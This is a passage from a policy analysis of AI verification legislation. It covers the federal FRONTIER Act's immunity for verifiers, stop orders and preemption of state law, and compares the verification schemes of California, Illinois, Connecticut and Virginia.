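The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers immunity throughout the country. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, the victims could not sue the IVO under the law of any state. California could grant this protection only under its own law, not under the laws of other states. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct. Financial losses are not covered, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO. A victim who could sue would have to prove the claim by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and would lose if the IVO had followed the Act and the Under Secretary's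 rules.

Without immunity, competent organizations might stay out of the market, because a small verifier could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might struggle to find an insurer that would. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for verifiers to be careful. Credit rating agencies had similar protection before the 2008 financial crisis. An IVO's immunity depends on whether it held a license when it did the assessment, so revoking the license after a disaster would not restore the victims' right to sue.

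The immunity's scope is also odd. It covers losses from catastrophic risks but apparently not from smaller accidents, so a verifier might be better protected from lawsuits over an accident that killed 60 people than over one that killed ten. It does not cover the unlicensed auditors of large developers. Unlike the safe harbor in Ball's proposal, it also does not protect the developers themselves.

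The other provision is the Secretary's stop order, which would bind the developer and its affiliates wherever they operated, along with anyone who knowingly helped them evade it. A state might forbid a model's sale to its own residents, or order a company based there to stop work on it, but the company could continue elsewhere. If the developer had already released the model's weights, though, independent users who had downloaded them could probably keep running their copies despite the Secretary's order.

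Congress can also restrain the executive branch. Under the Act, the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### The part left to state attorneys general

States would help enforce the federal rules but would have no say in which verifiers get a license or when one loses it. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, assessment reports and the IVOs' referrals, and could sue a developer for the Act's daily civil penalties.

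The US Attorney General has priority over the states in bringing suits. A state must normally give notice before suing, and the federal government may join the case. If the US Attorney General has already sued over the same violation, the state cannot. If the federal suit comes later, the state's case stops until the federal one ends, and resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. This spares developers from defending the same case many times, but a federal suit pursued with little effort could hold up a stronger state one for years.

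Suppose Ohio's attorney general has opted in and receives the IVO's referral on May 13. The attorney general would know about the danger but would have no power under the Act to stop the model. He or she could sue if the developer had withheld records or missed a filing, but a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. If the Secretary of Commerce did nothing, the attorney general would have to find a basis for acting in Ohio's general laws.

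It is also unclear how much of each report the states would see. One provision lets them receive the IVO's reports, another has the developer send them redacted copies, and a third reserves the full version for federal officials. A state that considers a redaction too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it, which takes up to 30 days. The Under Secretary could resolve some of this uncertainty by regulation.

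### How the June draft differed

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it ran to 269 pages and included audits of the leading developers every six months and a three-year freeze on state laws. Under the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a licensed IVO would both check whether a developer had complied with the law and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill separates these two jobs.

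The draft also used lower thresholds. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft's main requirements applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and CAISI would license the IVOs. Under the draft, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue would have faced a licensed verifier twice a year. Under the July bill, it would need only an annual audit by an unlicensed firm, assuming it had spent enough on AI to count as large. The July bill is less strict for middle-sized developers, but it defines catastrophic risk more broadly by including cyber weapons.

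Moving the licensing power from CAISI to a new Under Secretary may weaken that power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the position in a single line of its definitions. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill authorizes no money and no special hiring, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. Yet the new office would have to write all the main regulations within 180 days.

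This criticism is convincing, but the sponsors could answer it by restoring the money and hiring powers that were in the draft, without redesigning the system. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, though to supply testing methods that licensing officials could use.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the sponsors' changes but asked for more. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that a market of private verifiers would take years to set up, while the July bill's limits on state law would apply immediately and never expire.

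The bill's deadlines support ARI's claim about the delay. If the Act became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing regulations would be due by August 28. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO six months later, very large developers would have a year, until about the end of February 2029, to hire one. The first regular report might not arrive until that August, two and a half years after enactment. It could take longer, because the bill sets no deadline for the first license. The developers' year to hire begins once one IVO is licensed and can take a client, even if several developers then have to compete for its time.

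The annual compliance audits would start sooner, within a year of enactment. But the developers' frameworks are due on the same date, so some of the first auditors might have very little conduct to examine.

ARI also complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, and dropping it seems a mistake. An IVO is an outside body that sees what the developer shows it, so employees may be the only people who know what it didn't see.

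ARI's other main objection is that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. It credits the bill with letting the government halt a model after release, but doubts that a company with a strong incentive to release should weigh the benefits against the risks. An IVO would review that judgment, but the developer could release the model before the next report. Requiring approval before release would close this gap but would also delay every safe model.

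The sponsors have answered critics mainly by changing the bill. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the draft's preemption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption, Charlie Bullock, a critic of the draft, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan credited "rigorous, good-faith feedback" for the improvements and urged Congress to act "before the next major incident." TechNet, an industry trade group, was more guarded, calling the draft a constructive starting point and welcoming the bill as part of a continuing conversation.

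Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the size tiers by arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is a fair reason to have tiers, but not to exempt a company that spends $12 billion on AI simply because it has no customers.

### The bill after the November election

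The July bill began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees. One of the Democrats, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted to add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face attack. But LegiScan showed no committee action that month. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

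After the election, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version still relies on IVOs under a Commerce Department regulator but would not preempt stronger state laws. This makes ARI's objection about timing much weaker, since those states could continue their own oversight while the federal system got started. It may also be why the bill's Republican co-leader, Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him.

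The bill now has two rivals, and neither would preempt stronger state laws. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models directly. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. They describe FRONTIER as the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

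Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help Trahan get a hearing. But H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends early that month, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

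## The case for state oversight: action, experiment and a second line of defense

Trahan agreed in November to leave stronger state laws in place, after months of pressure from across the political spectrum. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the June draft's preemption "illegitimate as a democratic matter" because it would stop people from governing themselves, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Rep. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner reported. The state legislators who wrote to Congress in June were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

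New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said, "Every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (Carrier Management, 2025). She helped lead a letter to Congress that 36 attorneys general signed, including those of Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee. But the letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State AI Laws* summarizes, is mostly about scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. Victims of these complain to their state's attorney general, while nobody is likely to complain about a weak biosecurity test, because the public won't know it was weak. General support for state AI laws is therefore only indirect support for state oversight of verifiers.

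AI safety groups address the subject more directly, and they disagree about preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the same outlet that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," which leaves room for a strong federal law. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now endorsed the July bill despite its limits on the states, calling it imperfect but the strongest federal frontier bill so far.

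### The record in Congress

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws several times but has never done so. It came closest in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation. The vote was 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal money. According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025), the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. But Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that it endangered the whole $42 billion federal broadband program, as reported in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general also opposed the ban. A compromise to shorten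 the ban to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that even Sen. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to strip it. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who sponsored the amendment with Cantwell, said that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*). By March 2026 Blackburn was calling for "one federal rulebook for AI," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The vote is good evidence that senators didn't want to remove state laws without replacing them, but poor evidence of how they would vote on a national system of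 verification.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. In December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that it "wasn't the best place" for the measure but said they were looking at others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The proposals in 2026 have been narrower:

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace | Result |
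|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Nov.–Dec. 2025 | Defense bill | State AI laws | Congress left it out of the final law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Sponsors replaced the draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New developer duties on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting | Still in committee at last report |
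| Nov. 2026 | Trahan's revision | Laws less protective than the federal one | Trahan has published a summary |

### States acted while Congress did not

When Governor Newsom signed SB 813, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was taking the lead on assessing AI's risks "since Washington, D.C., is unable or unwilling to do so" (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the companion bill on registering AI auditors. In Illinois, SB 315 passed almost unanimously despite President Trump's warnings to the states. Its sponsor, Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*).

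Some people who want a strong federal system accept this argument too. Bullock thinks that only the federal government can run a really good audit program, but observes that state laws have so far been much easier to pass. A broad federal freeze would therefore do most of its harm by blocking future state laws. As models become more dangerous, states will probably pass measures in 2027 or 2028 that would have had no chance in 2026, whereas Congress might take years to update its own law.

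State laws also give Congress something to bargain with. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill and, according to Bullock, found one only after accepting substantial federal safety rules. If Congress had banned state regulation in 2025, Obernolte would have had less reason to accept compulsory verification in exchange for preemption.

However, only four states have legislated on verification, and one of them has only ordered a study. A Utah bill that would have made AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans failed this year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*. Its sponsor, Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia, still says that "silencing states is not the answer."

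Passing a law is also only the start of oversight. SB 813 does not take effect until January, so California has no record of supervising IVOs under it. The fact that states have acted is a strong reason to keep their authority until a federal replacement works, but a much weaker reason to keep it afterwards.

### What state experiments could teach

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory, trying out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. The idea suits verification because nobody knows how best to oversee a verifier. A state could, for instance, make verification compulsory or voluntary, and it could examine verifiers before they start work or merely keep a list of them. If Congress picks one design now, that design will apply to the whole country before anyone knows how well it works.

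California's disclosure law, SB 53, has already been useful because it exposed a weakness in its own design within months. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework but sets no real standard for the framework's quality. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied with a bare-bones document that describes its precautions in general terms. The June federal draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents.

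Colorado's experience is harder to interpret. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed a federal moratorium while admitting that the state's own AI anti-discrimination law had "much room for improvement" (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*). The legislature replaced that law in May 2026. Colorado may have corrected a mistake that the rest of the country never had to share, or it may just have retreated. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, and the privacy group EPIC complained that the new one dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

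Legislatures also copy one another's laws before they know whether those laws work, so the spread of a design is not evidence of its success. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, which had then been in force for about five months.

Catastrophes are too rare to show which design is best. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% under weak oversight and 0.5% under strong oversight. The chance of ten years without one is then about 90% under weak oversight and 95% under strong oversight. Someone who initially thought a state was equally likely to have either system would be only about 51% confident, after ten years without a catastrophe, that it had the strong one.

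More common harms would also be hard to use to compare the states' oversight, because people in different states use the same models. If Illinois's auditors persuade a developer to fix a flaw, people in Connecticut get the safer model too. Comparing accident rates in the two states would show no difference, however good the Illinois audit was.

States could learn much more by testing the verifiers. They could plant 20 weaknesses in a model, give it to verifiers working under each state's rules, and count how many each verifier found. If verifiers in one state typically found 16 and those in another found eight, legislators would have evidence to act on. The test would need several verifiers from each state, since otherwise it might compare two firms rather than two systems of oversight. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which is studying a possible IVO framework, would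 be a natural choice to organize the comparison and publish it, but it can't make other states take part.

A federal overseer could run some of these experiments itself. The FRONTIER Act lets each IVO propose its own methods, so a single licensing office could compare several ways of testing a model. Having several state overseers would make it easier to compare ways of running the licensing office too, but that variety will be wasted unless someone measures the results.

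### A second overseer

If Congress gave one federal office sole charge of verifiers, oversight would depend entirely on that office. The office might come to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Congress might cut its budget, or a new administration might change its priorities.

All of this is plausible. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" if the July bill passes in anything like its current form. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce them, the June draft's rules would be "just words on paper." Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to stop a dangerous model, and Bullock says that Howard Lutnick, who holds that post, has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns.

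Federal policy has also changed direction quickly. After months focused on preempting state safety laws, the administration used export controls on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not that decision was right, the fact that federal priorities can change this much in half a year is a good reason to have a second overseer.

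Suppose that a federal overseer is ineffective 20% of the time and a state overseer 30% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be ineffective at once only 6% of the time. But the same developers lobby both governments, so the failures probably tend to coincide. If the state overseer is ineffective 60% of the time when the federal one is, the joint figure doubles to 12%, which is still well below the 20% for a federal overseer alone.

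Evidence suggests that state and federal oversight are not fully independent. StateScoop reported that Tennessee legislators significantly narrowed a bill on catastrophic risk and child safety after hearing from the White House. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and put at risk some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. A federal government that turned against oversight might therefore weaken state overseers as well as its own.

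A second overseer also helps less if both rely on the same verifier. If a careless IVO misses a flaw and sends the same reassuring report to Washington and Sacramento, both governments will probably believe it. The state adds protection against a bad verifier only if it can investigate itself or order a second assessment. Each overseer may also assume the other has checked.

The second overseer must already be working when the first one fails. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years, but a state without a program during those years would have no trained staff and no relationship with the verifiers. A floor like the one in Trahan's revision would let states keep their programs running.

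### The reach of a large state

Developers seldom build a separate model for each state, so one state's rule can protect people everywhere. Fathom is counting on this, and its co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* that state verification laws could "become national, even if it doesn't come federal."

This works only if obeying the rule costs a developer less than leaving the state, and audits meet that condition fairly easily. Illinois has a little under 4% of the US population, so a developer with $5 billion in US revenue might earn about $200 million there. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, it would be worth paying for a $5 million audit to keep the business. Illinois would have much less power to require a $500 million change to the model, because the developer might withdraw from the state instead, unless a larger state such as California demanded the same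 change.

California, the most populous state, has a weaker rule than Illinois. Its verification scheme is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it and keep all its Californian customers, and the size of the state's market adds no pressure to take part. A developer might still volunteer to reassure customers elsewhere. Illinois requires an audit, and anyone in the country can benefit if it exposes a broken promise.

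The obvious democratic objection is that if Illinois can change a model that Texans use, Texans live under a rule they had no vote on and can't repeal. Teachout's principle of self-government therefore counts against oversight by another state. James's version has the same problem, because it justifies state rules by the protection they give the state's own residents.

How serious this is depends on what the rule does. An audit of whether a company kept its own promises takes almost nothing from a Texan, but if California keeps a model off the market, that Texan might lose a useful product or wait months for it. Large states therefore have a better claim to set national rules on disclosure and audits than on whether developers may release a model. Without a state or federal rule, the decision is made by company executives, whom Texans didn't elect either. Congress can also replace a state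 rule at any time if it thinks the rule is unfair to the rest of the country.

Supporters of state oversight can't fully rely on both this argument and the argument from experiment. Experiments require states to have different systems with separate results. If developers everywhere follow the strictest state's rule, it becomes the national rule and there is little left to compare it with.

### Is there a patchwork of verification laws?

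President Trump asked in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The larger counts of state AI laws seem to support his complaint, but the laws they include have little to do with who checks a developer's safeguards against biological weapons. Public Citizen found that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked at least 200 laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Those laws range from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars.

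Illinois's audit is the only one that frontier developers must undergo, even with Connecticut and New York included. It checks only whether a company followed its own policies, so no two states can yet force a developer to satisfy contradictory judgments about whether its safeguards are good enough.

The laws on transparency and incident reporting differ somewhat more. Bullock calls the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois "substantially identical," but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists several differences in the rest:

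| | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for later violations |
| Regular filings on ownership and business information | Not required | Required of large developers |

A company can meet the deadlines by reporting imminent dangers within 24 hours and everything else within 72. It would have to track some differences in definitions and forms, but obeying one state's law would not mean breaking another's.

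The complaint is more reasonable as a forecast. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Earlier versions of Virginia's bill would have licensed IVOs. If Virginia returned to that plan and several other states followed with compulsory assessments and their own approved lists, a developer might have to hire a different verifier in each state. Illinois's law would add little to the problem, because it requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" rather than an Illinois license, so a firm approved elsewhere could presumably do the work.

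Congress could wait to see whether this happens, or require states to accept verifiers approved by other states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead have stopped any state from adding new audit duties, when only one state had such duties.

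## How California, Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia arrange verification

The four states that have legislated on AI verification arrange it very differently, and secondhand accounts often get the details wrong. For example, *SB 813* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker GovBuddy, summarizes the California law as creating a safety commission, but the legislature removed the commission before the final vote, and the enacted text further down the same page doesn't include it.

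The enacted texts provide for the following:

| | California (SB 813, AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | Connecticut (SB 5) | Virginia (SB 384, HB 797) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes verification | Anyone developing or using AI who volunteers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone with an AI model who volunteers | Nobody yet |
| Who approves verifiers | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | Nobody; the developer chooses | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | The study may consider a licensing agency |
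| Standard | For IVOs, methods they propose; for auditors, California law | The Act's framework and disclosure rules, including the developer's own framework | Risk levels the verifier proposes, plus minimum standards in its agreement with the state | None yet |
| Who receives the results | The developer, for registered auditors' reports | The developer; the public and state officials get a redacted copy | The state gets data and an annual report from each verifier | Not applicable |
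| What the developer gains | A court may consider the audit | No legal protection, but it avoids a penalty | Evidence for some private lawsuits | Nothing |
| Timing | IVO criteria by January 1, 2028; compulsory auditor registration from January 1, 2029 | Annual audits from January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030 | Study due November 1, 2026 |

### Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors

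Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This includes revenue earned outside Illinois, so a company with few customers in the state can still be subject to the audit.

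Illinois's revenue test excludes some companies that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover. A developer with $300 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would need an annual audit under the federal bill, but not in Illinois.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The company must publish a framework covering ten subjects and comply with it. It must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore report that a company had exaggerated its test results, but the Act sets no minimum quality for the tests.

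No Illinois official approves the auditor in advance. The rules on the auditor's competence, financial ties and fees match those for unlicensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act. A developer that hired an unqualified firm would presumably find out only after the audit, if the attorney general argued that it didn't count.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials might see little more than the public does, because they can ask for access to the report but the company may still redact trade secrets and security information. But another provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies.

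A company that passes gets no protection from lawsuits. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that, which may be too little. If an audit cost $5 million, a company that skipped two would save $10 million and pay at most $4 million in penalties. A compliance audit might cost much less than that, and openly defying the law would hurt a company's reputation. Still, the FRONTIER Act's penalties, which can reach $1 million a day, would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

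In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028. As with the FRONTIER Act, the first auditors will therefore have little to examine under the new law, although many large developers will already have frameworks because of California's SB 53. Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, which prevents Chicago and other home-rule cities from adding their own rules.

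### California regulates the people who sell audits

California will regulate verifiers through an optional designation for IVOs and a compulsory registry for AI auditors, but it doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier.

California legislators wrote audit duties into bills on frontier models, chatbots and health care, then removed them. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures or rules of conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis for a July hearing, that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a system for deciding who could do them.

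On that view, California is building the profession first and may require audits later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with more required or expected audits. BSA, a software industry group, objects that the state should first work out where verification is necessary. That order would make sense if there were plenty of time, but Illinois will require audits from 2028, and auditors need to be ready by then.

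Sen. Jerry McNerney says that SB 813 takes effect on January 1, but there probably won't be a designated IVO by then. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The law sets no deadline for the first designation.

An applicant must show that it is qualified and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. It could lose its status if it misled the agency, lost its independence or had poor cybersecurity.

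Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, relevant changes in its governance or funding, and changes to its application. These reports cover only the IVO itself, so California might not learn what the IVO found at any company.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers a wider group. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must give the agency its contact details, certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. The law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it.

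The rules after registration are stricter. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job at the company during the audit, and people who had a relevant job there in the past 12 months may not audit it. Auditors must assign people with the necessary skills and keep their records for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

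Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints against them. This is reasonable for conflicts of interest, which accountants have long dealt with, but it provides less assurance that an accounting firm can tell a good biosecurity test from a bad one.

Under AB 1405 the auditor gives its report to the company, and neither California law requires the company to publish it. Since verification is voluntary, a developer could commission an audit, advertise a good result and say nothing about a bad one. It could also try a second auditor. Customers would need to know how many unfavorable reports stayed private to judge the favorable ones from California developers, but nobody has to disclose that number.

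### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 originally offered developers much more legal protection. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI products, and certification would have been a defense against lawsuits for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this near total immunity. The defense would have failed only if the defendant's misconduct was intentional, and it would have protected businesses that used a certified product as well as the developer.

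The committee imagined a company that notices serious safety problems with a certified self-driving system but puts its vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the system's developer. A coalition of technology-policy and children's groups described an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would have kept the defense even if the attorney general had begun removing the certifier's designation.

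The committee's main objection was that immunity removes the incentive to be careful. A business that can be sued for negligence has a reason to look for dangers. Under the bill, not looking would have been legally safer, because anything the business found might help prove that the harm was intentional. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a careful developer didn't need a new defense.

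McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, similar to the one in Minnesota's bill. Businesses using the product would no longer be covered. The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for the certifiers.

The next major rewrite removed the presumption. The coalition had asked legislators to remove the liability shield, though its request may not have been the only reason they did so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the rewrite also moved the power to designate verifiers from the attorney general to a new commission. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise for the job.

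Industry then objected on new grounds. TechNet argued that the bill lacked "clear incentives," according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (January 2026). This is a real difficulty for voluntary verification, because the reward that might have attracted developers would have come at the expense of the people their products injured. A smaller reward is fairer to those people but gives developers less reason to volunteer.

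By June the commission's role had expanded, and its seven members would write one set of standards for complying with California law and another for going well beyond it. IVOs would apply the second set. The Chamber argued that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill didn't say whether the standards would go through the normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. TechNet objected to California having its own definition of advanced safety while Connecticut and Ohio were developing different systems.

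The author responded in July with amendments that told the commission to avoid duplicating other audits and allowed courts to treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit, but not conclusive. Later that summer the legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards, leaving the Government Operations Agency with the narrower job of choosing and supervising IVOs. The Senate approved the final changes 37 to 0. BSA still worried that the state would favor particular testing methods too early, and that people would come to expect a state-designated verifier even where another kind of check made more sense.

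The only remaining part of the legal reward is the July clause on lawsuits, which may not do much. It covers audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter," but the agency no longer has to write safety standards for AI models. It could presumably endorse existing ones, with help from the working groups that the law requires. Until it does, a developer may have no recognized standard to rely on. Even then, the clause would give developers little beyond what the Consumer Attorneys thought developers already had.

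An unfavorable audit could also help an injured person suing the developer. If a registered auditor had told the developer to fix a weak safeguard and the developer did nothing, the plaintiff would want the jury to know.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's SB 5 on May 27, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). One section of the act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), creates a verification pilot. The pilot is open to all kinds of AI models and covers injury, property damage, loss of privacy and other harms, so a verifier might never examine a frontier model. Fathom reports that the legislature also passed HB 5222, which contains a similar pilot.

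An organization that wants one of the five places must name the risks it would check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose measurements and targets. It then signs an agreement with the Department of Consumer Protection that defines the scope of its work and sets minimum standards. As in Minnesota's bill, the verifier makes the first proposal. For instance, it might propose to approve medical chatbots that give dangerous advice about doses in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, and the department could insist on fewer than one in a million.

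The department has broad powers, for a small pilot, to remove a verifier. It can do so if the verifier's process is ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes the harm the verifier was supposed to check for and this exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. It can also remove a verifier if keeping it would not be in the public interest.

A developer that passes can use the verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only for harms within the scope the state approved. For example, a chatbot maker verified for dosage errors couldn't use the verification in a lawsuit over advice that encouraged self-harm. The verification is not admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

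Developers that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored its corrections are supposed to lose this benefit. But the wording exempts them from the whole evidence rule, including the ban on using a verification against the state. Read literally, it might let a reckless developer avoid that ban and rely on the ordinary rules of evidence instead. A court would probably try to avoid this result, but the legislature could easily fix the wording.

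The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. That is too soon to learn whether verification prevents rare accidents, but it should be long enough to show whether developers will volunteer for such a modest reward. The evaluation must also recommend legislation on reciprocity with other states where that would be advantageous.

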